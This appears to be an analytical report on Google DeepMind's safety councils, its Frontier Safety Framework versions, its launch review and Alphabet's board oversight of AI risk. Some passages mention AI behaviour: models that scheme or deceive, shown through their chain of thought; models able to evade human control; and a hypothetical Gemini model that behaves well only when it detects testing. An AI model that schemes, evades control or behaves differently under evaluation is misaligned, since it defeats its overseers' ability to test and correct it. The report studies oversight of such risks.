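Legg also rejected claims that AGI had already arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun after the company released GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Legg replied that it was unclear whether Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

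Shane Legg stood by his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. In December 2025 he had described minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI, which he expected three to six years later, would cover the whole range of human thought, including the invention of new scientific theories.

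His forecast puts AGI within a couple of years, which in his view leaves the council little time to settle its methods. He has also proposed a test for minimal AGI. A system would have to pass at all the usual human cognitive tasks, and then teams with full access to its workings would have to search for weaknesses for months and find none. He meant the test as a way to recognise AGI, not as a requirement for commercial release.

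### The DeepMind Institute

Legg is also a director and the managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays by researchers at Google DeepMind, in the rest of Google and outside the company, on subjects including science, education and philosophy. Its directors expect the writers to disagree with one another, and the essays do not represent Google's official view.

The first essays on the DeepMind Institute's home page include an assessment of eleven policies for handling the economic disruption that AI might cause, and a proposal by Stephen Cave for a more modest kind of utopian thinking. In the essay closest to the council's work, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should keep a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, readable to people because it may reveal scheming or deception. According to 凤凰网, they saw a worrying decline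 in this transparency in GPT-6 Astra. They thought competition might weaken companies' incentive to preserve it and that regulation could help. They also thought developers could keep building more capable models if they designed for transparency from the start.

The institute's announced tasks do not include reviewing models, but its essays may still influence the council because Legg leads the council and edits the essays. As managing editor, he can only publish Shah and Dragan's case for readable reasoning, but if it persuaded him, he could ask the council to recommend such reasoning for the next Gemini model.

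## What the Frontier Safety Framework lets the councils decide

Version 2.0 of the Framework appears to be the only public document that gives either council the power to approve anything. It does so in a single sentence, which applied for about seven and a half months, until Google replaced version 2.0 in September 2025.

The councils' leaders helped write the rules. Shane Legg and Helen King were among the seven people who led the work on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024). King also helped lead the work on *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), and Legg and Lila Ibrahim contributed to it. Because people who knew what each council did worked on both texts, the loose wording about approval is probably deliberate. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) have no acknowledgements. Version 3.1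 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), an article for an advertising trade site.

### Who does what in each version

Under the Framework, a council could approve the response plans Google needs when a model reaches an alert threshold, accept the safety cases it needs when a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL), check that staff follow the Framework, or approve changes to its text. The table shows who Google assigned to each job.

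| Job | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a response plan | Nobody named: "we will formulate a response plan" | Bodies "such as" the two councils "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Accepting a safety case | Nobody named; release waits until safeguards "meet the target" | "the appropriate corporate governance body" | "the appropriate governance function" | "the appropriate governance function", which also judges the remaining risk |
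| Checking that Google follows the Framework | Nobody named | AGI Safety Council "will periodically review the implementation" | Google assesses "our adherence"; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result | Same wording as version 3.0 |
| Approving changes to the Framework | Nobody named | Nobody named | "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new text | Same wording as version 3.0 |

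Version 1.0 of the framework named no approvers, perhaps because Google DeepMind called it a pilot in 2024 and aimed to have it working by early 2025. Version 2.0, published just as the rules were due to take effect, had a governance section that named the councils. Google removed that section in version 3.0.

Whether to accept a safety case is the decision with the most force, because Google does not allow the release until somebody accepts it. Google never linked the councils to that decision. In version 2.0, the sentence that names the councils covers only response plans. The rule on safety cases, several pages earlier, mentions only a "corporate governance body", a phrase Google DeepMind (2025) also used in its post announcing version 2.0. Google most likely had the same councils in mind in both places, but nothing in the text required it to send a safety case to either of them.

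Google has since widened this decision, so on paper the unnamed governance function now has more to decide than the councils ever had. Version 2.0 required an accepted safety case only before "general availability", meaning a public release without significant restrictions on users. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to every external release and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, to large-scale use inside the company. Version 3.1 applies the review, without a full safety case, to models at the lower TCL. Staff must also send material updates to a safety case back to the governance function after release, which version 2.0 did not require.

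The change from "body" to "function" may matter too. A governance body is normally a group of people who meet, whereas a function could be a department or a single executive. Google uses both terms in versions 3.0 and 3.1, where the "function" accepts safety cases and the "bodies" review updates to the Framework. It has not explained the difference and may not have intended one.

Version 2.0 gave the AGI Safety Council the job of periodically reviewing how Google was putting the Framework into practice. This was the only job it gave to one council without qualification. Google didn't define "periodically" or say what would happen if the council found a failure, but no other body could do the review in its place. Version 3.0 is better in some ways, since it requires an assessment of Google's adherence at least once a year, but it no longer guarantees that the AGI Safety Council will see the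 result.

No version of the Framework requires anyone to approve changes to it. Since version 3.0, the governance bodies "review" a new text, which is weaker than the "reviewed and approved" that version 2.0 used for response plans. Version 2.0 had no rule on who should agree to a revision, so Google could remove the councils' names without their documented consent.

### What the wording of version 2.0 allowed

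Google DeepMind wrote that "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council would review and approve a response plan. This wording leaves open which bodies, and how many, would do so.

"And/or" means that any one of the three bodies could be enough. "Such as" means the list only gives examples, so Google could also have used a body that it did not list. "Appropriate" implies that somebody chose the reviewers for each plan, but Google did not say who.

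Under this wording, the Trust & Compliance Council could have approved the response plan for a new Gemini model by itself, and neither of the laboratory's councils would have needed to see it. Version 2.0 does not describe the Trust & Compliance Council's members, chair or remit. Its name suggests a company-wide group concerned with legal compliance, and Google placed it within Google rather than Google DeepMind. If that is right, the parent company could approve plans for the laboratory's models on its own from the start.

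The framework does not state which council handles which risk or what happens if a council closes. There are practical reasons for this loose wording. A model that helps with hacking and a model that deceives its users call for different expertise, and sending every plan to all three councils could slow an urgent response. A company may also rename or merge its committees between editions of a public document. Google could have dealt with both problems by including those two details.

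The sentence also gives no deadline for the approval. A council had to approve the plan "when alert thresholds are reached", but Google did not say that a release must wait for that approval.

Still, an approving council could have had a large say, because a plan could include a pause. In version 1.0, Google wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols, if a model reached a threshold before the right safeguards were ready. Version 2.0 softened this to a response plan that "may involve" a hold. A council asked to approve a weak plan could therefore have pointed to a stronger option in the company's own text. Google left that option out of versions 3.0 and 3.1. Once a model reaches a CCL, development still depends on adequate security for its weights, the files that contain what it has learned, but neither version provides for pausing the training of a model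 whose safeguards are not ready.

### The same model on three dates

Suppose Google has a model that makes serious cyberattacks much cheaper. Its test results have crossed the alert threshold for the cyber CCL, but the model has not reached the CCL itself.

In March 2025, version 2.0 of the framework applies. Staff work out how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL), bring in experts if they need them, and write a response plan. At least one governance body must approve the plan. This could be the AGI Safety Council, since the risk is extreme, or the Responsibility and Safety Council, since a product launch is coming. If Google decides in April that the model has reached the CCL, the model needs a safety case, which a body the framework doesn't name must find adequate before general release. A release to a limited group of customers under significant restrictions would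 not need a safety case.

By November 2025, version 3.0 applies and defines the CCL differently. Under the earlier definition, a model reached the CCL if it cut the resources needed for high-impact attacks to about a tenth. Under the new one, it reaches the CCL if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The same results might therefore lead to a different answer, but suppose the model is still just past the alert threshold. Staff write a response plan as before, but nobody has to approve it now. Because the model is below the CCL, Google deems its severe risk acceptable for release. If the model later reaches the CCL, the governance function must accept a safety case before any external release, even to a few customers.

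As of May 2026, the response plan still has no named approver under version 3.1. The new lower tier does not help, because Google has set TCLs for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might evade human control, but not for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind also added that a plan may include updating the alert threshold, provided the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, since constant alerts are of little use. But it also lets the people who set the threshold change it after a model reaches it, and the published rules don't require anyone else to review the change.

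If the model reaches the CCL in May 2026, the governance function has to find the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety case as part of the evidence. The recommended protection for the model's weights is also stronger than in November, and Google has to secure them adequately even if only its own staff use the model. The governance function does not have to approve such internal use, because Google considers its background checks and access restrictions enough protection against employees misusing such a model. The rule differs for models that could speed up AI research. If the research agent discussed with the AGI Safety Council reached one of the relevant capability levels, the governance function would have to judge the risk before Google used the agent to automate AI research.

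Since September 2025, no published rule has required anyone to sign off on a model that has reached the alert threshold but not the critical capability level (CCL). Gemini 3.1 Pro was in that range for cyberattacks. Google may well have kept an internal rule that requires sign-off.

### How the governance function may judge a model

Since version 3.0, the test for release has been whether safeguards have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm to an acceptable level. Google admits that this judgment is partly subjective. The governance function may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access to the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

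A council may also consider what competitors have released. If another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release adds less risk, because an attacker could use the other model. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer applies it, the least careful company in effect sets the standard for the others. A council that wanted to object to a release on safety grounds would have to answer this argument, which the Framework expressly allows.

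Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google normally runs a "critical capability assessment", which compares the model's dangerous capabilities with the danger levels. A footnote in version 3.1 allows Google to skip this assessment for low-risk external releases, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers. The governance function must first judge that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a danger level.

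For example, Google might want to lend an early version of a Gemini model to twenty outside security researchers. The governance function assumes that the model can greatly help attackers and asks whether the release would still be safe. It might decide that the release is safe because the researchers have signed agreements, cannot copy the model and are monitored. Google can then give them the model without finishing the tests, which may be sensible if the researchers' job is to look for the dangers that the tests measure.

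The exemption has limits, since the governance function still needs a safety case if it assumes that a CCL has been reached. It is also stricter in one respect than version 2.0, which required no safety case for a limited release. Its weakness is that Google gives no number for "small" and does not state who decides that a release is low-risk. If the product team decides and the governance function merely agrees, the exemption could come to cover more releases. Neither council has a documented right to be consulted.

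### What the law asks Google to describe

Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to require the largest AI developers to describe how they assign responsibility internally. Google added its paragraph on governance in version 3.1 of the framework, after the first of these rules took effect.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company can show it meets those duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Google announced that month that it would sign. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories write a framework that describes how they allocate responsibility for systemic risk.

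The code requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing its handling of risk, managing the risks from day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. A signatory should spread these tasks across its organisation, from the board or another suitable independent body, such as a council, down to the operational teams and any auditors. One way to satisfy the code is to give the support and monitoring task to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. That would presumably rule out Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs both at Google DeepMind.

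In version 3.1, Google largely restates the code's instruction as a fact, writing that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". But the paragraph doesn't identify who oversees the risks, who manages them or who provides the assurance, so it falls short of the description of responsibilities that the code asks for.

The public text may differ from the one regulators hold, though. Signatories give their full frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and can publish a summary with sensitive material removed. Google may have sent the AI Office a longer version that names the councils, but this is conjecture, because Google has not said whether the two texts differ.

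California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing, among other subjects, their approach to the internal governance practices that ensure they carry out their own processes. Google's paragraph describes a governance structure "designed to ensure the robust implementation" of the Framework, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems. This probably meets the literal requirement, since the law does not require companies to name their committees.

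SB 53 also requires a company to explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. Version 3.1 does better here, because it at least specifies when the governance function must act. For internal use, the function has a role only if Google considers the use high-risk and the model has dangerous abilities in AI research or in evading control. A model that is dangerous only because it is good at hacking could therefore be in wide use inside Google without a decision by the governance function. A court or the state's attorney general would have to settle whether this satisfies the law.

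The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to substantial changes that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal governance. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

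Google's paragraph would probably pass in New York for the same reason as in California, but New York is also setting up an office to oversee large developers. An official there could ask Google which body accepts its safety cases. The paragraph mentions no role or person, so the original requirement to designate senior staff would have been harder for Google to meet with it.

### The criticism of version 3.1

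The most detailed criticism comes from a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies AI policy. In the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the researcher argues that the governance section is too vague about decisions because Google does not assign them to particular people, describe how staff escalate a problem, state "who can block a deployment" or explain how it settles disputes between its own teams. Google thanked GovAI for input on version 2.0 of the Framework, but the post represents the researcher's own view, not GovAI's official position.

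The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the earlier versions. Version 2.0 named three councils but did not settle who could block a release, because it left the safety case to an unidentified body. It also did not explain what would happen if the AGI Safety Council rejected a plan that the RSC had approved. The deletion deprived outsiders of a list of likely decision-makers and the AGI Safety Council's review of the Framework, but they had never had a clear account of a veto.

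The researcher also wants firmer commitments on outside review. Google says it involves external experts "as needed" but does not specify when, in what role or with what information. Anthropic, by comparison, has promised to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Outside reviewers could ask who the internal decision-maker is, though they would not replace that person.

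However, the researcher welcomes that Google has apparently not written a separate compliance document, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, which both published one to meet their duties under SB 53 and the European rules. Google seems to rely on the Framework for everything, which keeps its promises in one place. This also makes the governance paragraph more important, because it has to satisfy regulators as well as inform the public.

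An outsider can test a named committee by asking its members, or a former employee, whether it saw a particular plan. The phrase "appropriate governance function" names no committee, so Google could accurately claim to have followed its own rule after almost any internal process. Naming a committee is still weak evidence of safety, because one company can publish the names of impressive committees that meet twice a year and approve everything, while another runs a strict review that it never describes.

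Rijo treats three of the six changes in version 3.1 as editorial, including the added description of internal governance. His reading fits the text, since the added paragraph creates no new reviewer or step.

### Why Google may have removed the names

Google has not explained the deletion. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* without mentioning either council or the missing governance section. As far as the public record shows, King was then co-chair of one of the councils that the new version omitted. The three wrote that they had drawn on lessons from putting earlier versions into practice. Those lessons could have included something about approvals, but any account of Google's motives is conjecture.

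The company may have made the deletion because it was reorganising, or expected to. Google had moved its responsible AI teams into the laboratory in 2024, and DIGITIMES reported a move in the opposite direction in August 2026. Either move could have made a published list of committees out of date. But no public evidence shows that either council closed or merged in 2025. Google DeepMind was still describing the RSC's reviews that December and still listed both councils on its website the following March. The reported 2026 transfer came nearly a year after the deletion, so it could be the reason only if Google had planned it long in advance.

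A second explanation is that the Framework changed from a Google DeepMind document to a Google one. The GovAI researcher notes that version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind", though the change came with version 3.0. The new wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because in version 2.0 the words "Google DeepMind" appear only in the titles of the two councils, so deleting the titles also removed the laboratory's name. A company-wide document could also have kept the councils, just as version 2.0 listed a Google council beside them.

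Legal caution has more support in the text. Version 3.0 came out seven weeks after the European duties began to apply. A new rule in its section on updates closely follows the code of practice. It requires Google to reassess the Framework every year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the text is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. Google also used the European term "systemic risk" in that section, then replaced it in version 3.1. So Google was very likely consulting the code when it removed the governance section.

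Google's lawyers had good reason to prefer general wording. Once the law requires a company to follow its published framework, each specific promise adds a way to violate it. If Google had kept the rule that named councils approve response plans, and a team had skipped that approval once, Google could have faced a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53. With no named approver, the same lapse would be much harder to prove. California's governor signed SB 53 a week after version 3.0 appeared, but legislators had already passed it, and the lawyers would have known its contents.

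Caution is not a complete explanation either. The European code mentions councils as a suitable place for oversight, so naming them might have helped Google comply. Lawyers were also involved when Google added the names. Tom Lue, the laboratory's general counsel when Semafor interviewed him, helped lead the work on version 2.0.

The explanation that matters most for the councils is that they lost the power to approve response plans. Google may have given it to another body, possibly the Launch Review forum, or stopped requiring approval. King's part in the announcement is slight evidence against this, since she might have been reluctant to present a text that took the power from her own council. But she may have agreed with the change, or her council may have approved few plans.

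California law did not require Google to give a reason for changing its framework in September 2025, because SB 53 had not yet taken effect. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers that make a material change to their frameworks to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Version 3.1 lists the changes made in that version but not in earlier ones, and its entry for version 3.0 contains only the date.

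## Launch review and Alphabet's board

Google writes in its *Progress Report* (2026), an annual account of its work on responsible AI, that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". No other body in the laboratory is currently known to have that power, and Google's rules for severe risks do not identify anyone who can stop a model. Google's managers, an advisory council on AGI and Alphabet's board are above the forum, and there is less evidence about the two safety councils at each step up.

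### The Launch Review forum

Google reviews models and applications separately. A new Gemini model goes to the Launch Review forum. An application built on the model goes through Google's "launch infrastructure", presumably internal software where teams register launches and collect sign-offs. Central risk experts also review applications, and some kinds of application have their own review forums. Before either a model or an application launches, Google evaluates the risks and whether its safeguards are sufficient, guided by the AI Principles.

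The separation matters because a model's risks depend partly on the product around it. When Gemini works inside the Chrome browser, it can go through a checkout and spend its user's money, which a version that only answers questions cannot do. For Chrome, Google added a second AI model that vetoes actions that do not match the user's request, limited the data the agent can reach, and required the user's confirmation for payments and social media posts. Google does not attribute these safeguards to a particular review, but a product review would settle details of this kind. The RSC may have advised the Chrome team, since its stated work includes advising product teams, but it has no documented role in approving products.

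Google has published very little about the forum, and its members, chair and voting rules are not publicly known. The forum approves releases, so it can presumably also withhold approval, but a senior manager may be able to overrule it or may chair it. If Koray Kavukcuoglu is the chair, the forum's approval is largely his own decision, so it is a check on the teams below him but not on him.

Google's passage on governance forums does not mention the RSC or the AGI Safety Council. The October 2023 letter described the RSC's recommendations on deploying models without saying who receives them, and the recipient could be the Launch Review forum. If so, the RSC would review a model during development, and the forum would see the RSC's conditions when it made the decision at the end. Alternatively, the forum may have taken over the RSC's work on releases as they became more frequent, leaving the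 RSC with research projects and collaborations. That seems less likely, because in December 2025 Google DeepMind still described the RSC as a reviewer of safety assessments.

Even less information is available about the AGI Safety Council, because its approval role under version 2.0 of the Framework covered response plans, not releases.

The forum might also be the "governance function" that accepts safety cases under the Framework. Both have to agree before certain models are released, and having two bodies judge the same release would be cumbersome. But the governance function also rules on some uses of models inside the company and receives updates to safety cases after launch, which are not launch reviews. The simplest arrangement would be for the forum to act as the governance function for releases and someone else to handle the rest, though this is a guess.

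### The AGI Futures Council

The AGI Futures Council, which is separate from the AGI Safety Council, consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It advises the board and management, and Google says it provides "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities, risks and impacts of developing AGI. Its topics include spreading the benefits widely, technical priorities in safety and security, ambitious scientific projects, and agreement on national and international standards.

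That description does not give the AGI Futures Council the power to approve, reject or delay a model. Its recommendations may well carry weight because they come from directors and senior managers, but the board or management still has to act on them. Google calls the council a complement to its launch reviews, although the council's agenda is so broad that it probably spends little time on individual releases.

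As far as is known, Google has not published the AGI Futures Council's founding date or a list of its members. The council is not among the five standing committees in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Alphabet reports the members and number of meetings of each standing committee, including the board's Executive Committee, which did not meet in 2025. Outsiders do not know whether the AGI Futures Council met that year.

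It also matters which directors take part, and Google's description doesn't specify them. Alphabet counts seven of its ten directors as independent. The other three are Sundar Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The description would be accurate if only those three attended, leaving the council with no independent director, or if the directors were John Hennessy, the board's chair and a computer scientist, and Frances Arnold, a professor of chemical engineering.

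Demis Hassabis would be an obvious participant, because the new role he and Pichai described to staff centres on AGI. He also works with Legg, so he could pass the AGI Safety Council's concerns to directors informally. But no public document shows that either man belongs to the AGI Futures Council or reports to it.

In response to a shareholder proposal about AI-generated misinformation, Alphabet's board wrote that Google manages AI risks "under the oversight of various internal committees" that include senior Google managers and Alphabet directors. The AGI Futures Council is the only known body with that mix of members. If the board was referring to it, "oversight" is a stronger term than Google uses, since Google describes the council's role as advisory. Shareholders could reasonably conclude from the board's answer that directors were supervising the work through these committees, which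 Google's account of the council doesn't support.

### The board's formal committees

Until October 2025, the board's Audit and Compliance Committee had a broad duty to oversee risk. Its remit covered Alphabet's "major risk exposures", including data privacy, competition, civil and human rights, and reputation, according to a shareholder resolution listed by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR, 2023). The quoted text does not mention AI, but Hennessy wrote in Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) that regular reports from the committee and from senior management kept the board involved in overseeing AI.

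In October 2025 the board divided this work between the old committee, which became the Audit Committee, and a new Risk and Compliance Committee.

Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*, last revised on 22 October 2025, does not mention AI. It makes the committee responsible for financial risks and for operations and infrastructure, particularly reliability, business continuity and capacity. That remit clearly covers a failure at a data centre that runs Gemini, but does not obviously cover a Gemini model that deceived its users.

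The Risk and Compliance Committee is the more natural place for such a problem. Under its charter, it helps the board oversee Alphabet's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks and the company's compliance with the law. In April 2026 the board told shareholders that the committee's oversight included AI-related risks "as needed". The committee's duty to oversee compliance may be firmer than that phrase suggests, because under California's SB 53 a serious breach of the Frontier Safety Framework would now be a legal matter as well as a safety one.

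The committee may request information from management and investigate matters brought to its attention, with full access to Alphabet's records and employees. The board's committees may also hire outside advisers without management's consent. The committee could therefore learn the councils' views by asking for the RSC's assessments or questioning Legg in private, though its members would have to know there was something to ask about. It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever done so.

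Roger Ferguson chairs both the Audit Committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee, and Marty Chávez and Robin Washington are the only other members of each. The Audit Committee met thirteen times in 2025. The Risk and Compliance Committee met once, but it had existed for only about ten weeks, so its number of meetings in 2026 should be more informative.

The board defends the present system by emphasising its directors' technical and scientific knowledge, but most of the directors it presents as experts are not on the Risk and Compliance Committee, which has the formal duty to examine risk. The board mentions the founders and Pichai first, then directors who have led universities and other large organisations. None of the founders, Pichai, Hennessy or Arnold sits on the committee. Its members include Ferguson and Chávez, who work for investment firms, and Washington, who is president and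 chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce. Their backgrounds do not make them poor judges of AI risk, and Alphabet allows other directors to attend committee meetings.

Alphabet describes the committee's subject as risks "facing Alphabet and its businesses", while the AGI Safety Council considers harm to the public. These risks overlap in the worst cases, since a company whose model helped cause a catastrophe would suffer badly too. They differ more when a release would cause moderate harm to many people but little harm to the company. A director who takes the committee's remit literally might give such a release little attention.

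### What shareholders have asked for

Investors have tried for several years to make the board's responsibility for AI more explicit. The 2023 resolution that ICCR lists, on the board's oversight of risk, won 8.40 per cent of the vote. In early 2024 the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) argued for a proposal on the board's oversight of the AI Principles, saying that outsiders could not tell how the board settled conflicts between those principles and Alphabet's financial goals. The RSC faces the same conflict whenever the principles count against a profitable project, and the company has not explained who settles it there either.

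The most relevant proposal, Proposal 12, came to a vote on 5 June 2026. Its lead filer was a pension plan of the United Church of Canada, acting through the Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE). It called for the board to write AI oversight into the Audit Committee's charter. The committee's tasks would have included reviewing how Alphabet was implementing its policies on developing and deploying AI, which presumably include the AI Principles and the Framework. Proposal 12 did not mention either council, but it would therefore have given a board committee an explicit duty to review the rules the two councils have applied.

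The filers objected that the board had removed civil and human rights from its committees' charters in October 2025, as spending on AI was rising fast. They pointed out that Microsoft, Cisco and other companies had assigned AI oversight to a board committee. SHARE (2026) also cited recent lawsuits, including a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations without consent. Its examples concern harm from products already on sale. An investor worried about the extreme risks that the AGI Safety Council studies would need a different argument, because those risks have not led to any settlements.

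Alphabet's board replied that all its directors oversee AI, "not just a single committee", and that the full board discusses AI strategy regularly and at length. It argued that broad charters let the committees adapt as new risks arise. According to ICCR (2026), this was the first time since the October changes that Alphabet had clarified who was responsible for the oversight.

The board's position has some merit. AI now affects almost every part of Alphabet's business, and the other directors might pay less attention if a single committee handled it. But a duty shared by ten people, including the chief executive and the two founders, is hard to check. A shareholder who asks whether a named committee reviewed the Framework this year can expect a definite answer, while the whole board could respond to the same question by saying only that it discusses AI regularly.

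The votes come from a filing Alphabet made a few days after the meeting, as analysed in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The last column is that analysis's estimate of support without the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to insiders.

| Proposal in June 2026 | Board's main reply | Votes in favour | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | The full board already oversees AI | 3.73% | 11.5% |
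| 13: outside assessment of action against AI-generated misinformation | Existing policies and testing address the risk | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| 14: report on risks from the data used for AI | Existing data rules provide oversight | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| 7: one vote for every share | The present structure gives stability and flexibility | 31.10% | 95.9% |

The board had also opposed every shareholder proposal the year before, according to Alphabet (2025). A proposal on AI data won 12.31 per cent of the vote that year, almost the same share as in 2026.

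In April 2026 Page held 27.4 per cent of the votes and Brin 25.3 per cent, a total of 52.7 per cent. Their share of the votes cast at a meeting is larger because some other shareholders do not vote. If both voted all their shares in June, they cast about 60 per cent of the votes on each shareholder proposal. No proposal could have passed without the support of at least one of them.

However, their control does not explain why Proposal 12 did so badly, because most other shareholders rejected it too. Support among those shareholders was an estimated 11.5 per cent, which is probably too high because the calculation assumes that every Class B share voted with the board. Large investors may simply prefer to let a board arrange its own committees. Nor did they turn against Ferguson, who chairs both the Audit Committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee and won re-election with 98.5 per cent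 of the vote.

The 2026 analysis also treats the Risk and Compliance Committee as a response to Proposal 12. That is doubtful, because the board set up the committee in October 2025 and the filers complain in the proposal about changes made that month. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* discusses the committee alongside Alphabet's settlement with shareholders, which it interprets as reflecting a wish to restrain an aggressive competitive culture. The settlement is a likelier origin, and it would mean that the board designed the committee mainly for legal compliance.

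### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, less than four months after shareholders rejected Proposal 12, Pichai signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for something similar. Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence* reports that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed it. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal obligation, although Trump called it "morally binding".

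Each company is to have four layers of control. It should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and give oversight to a committee of independent directors. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the internal and external auditors, and to make sure the company fixes any problems they identify.

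Google already does much of the monitoring through the tests it runs under the Framework. For the internal check, it could restore the AGI Safety Council's periodic review of the Framework, which the council lost in September 2025, give the council enough staff, and require it to report the results to the board.

Outside evaluation is harder to judge. Google gives the UK AI Security Institute early access to models and uses independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. In its February report, it claimed that this scrutiny "validates" its models' adherence to the Framework's safety practices. But testing a model does not audit the company's controls. An evaluator might find that Gemini refuses to help with a cyberattack without learning whether the right people saw the test results or whether anyone overruled them. The accord's third layer covers those controls.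 However, Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves. Google could therefore argue that its present evaluators already meet the commitment.

The obvious candidate for the board committee is the Risk and Compliance Committee. All three of its members are independent, and the board says the committee already deals with AI risks when necessary. The full board cannot take the role because Page, Brin and Pichai are not independent directors. This is hard to reconcile with the board's reply to Proposal 12.

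The accord could change the councils' position more than any shareholder proposal so far. If Alphabet followed it literally, the people who run Google DeepMind's safety controls would report to independent directors. But the commitment covers the teams that operate controls and the auditors who check them. The two councils mainly evaluate and advise, so Alphabet could follow the wording without including either council.

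Pichai confirmed the agreement in a post on X and highlighted Google's testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). According to Mint's account of the post, he did not name a committee or an auditor. It is unclear whether Alphabet has chosen either since then. A revised committee charter would be the clearest evidence, and the next proxy statement, probably due in spring 2027, would be an obvious place to report a decision.

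### From the councils to the board

Suppose the AGI Safety Council concludes that a new Gemini model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, and recommends more work before release. If the Launch Review forum hears about the recommendation, it can presumably withhold approval. If Kavukcuoglu disagrees, he may be able to release the model anyway. He reports to Pichai, the laboratory's only documented link to Alphabet's board. As of April 2026, nobody from Google DeepMind was an Alphabet director or executive officer.

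Pichai could report the finding to the other directors at their next meeting. It could also reach them through Alphabet's annual company-wide risk assessment, since the board says that management includes its AI reviews in its wider risk management. Or a manager might mention it at the AGI Futures Council. On each of these routes, as far as they are documented, someone in management decides whether to pass the warning on, and that person may have a reason to want the release.

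Alphabet has created a more direct route to its board for financial matters. Under the Audit Committee's charter, the committee's chair must meet the head of internal audit separately at least once a quarter. Employees can also send the committee anonymous concerns about accounting and auditing. The chief legal officer, Kent Walker, may contact the chair personally at any time about certain financial policies. His global affairs division was due to take over Helen King's team in September. No similar rule on AI safety is known for King, Lila Ibrahim or Legg, or for a researcher who thinks one of the councils is wrong.

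The table sets out the chain from the councils to the board.

| Link | What the receiving body can do | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| RSC to Launch Review forum | Approve model releases | No public document known |
| AGI Safety Council to Launch Review forum | Approve model releases | No public document known |
| Either council to the head of Google DeepMind | Presumably decide | Inferred from the company's structure and the word "recommendations" |
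| Head of Google DeepMind to Pichai | Direct the laboratory's head | Documented in Pichai's message to staff of August 2026 |
| AGI Safety Council to AGI Futures Council | Advise | No public document known |
| AGI Futures Council to the board and management | Consider its recommendations | Documented by Google |
| Management to the board and its committees | Oversee risk, request information, investigate | Documented by Alphabet |
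| Risk and Compliance Committee to the full board | Oversee the company as a whole | Documented by Alphabet |
| Either council directly to the board or one of its committees | Oversee risk, request information, investigate | No public document known |

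## What is known of how the councils have ruled

No known public source describes either council stopping or delaying a release. The same is true of the Institutional Review Committee, which reviewed DeepMind's projects before the 2023 merger. The company went ahead with every named project that public documents connect to one of these bodies.

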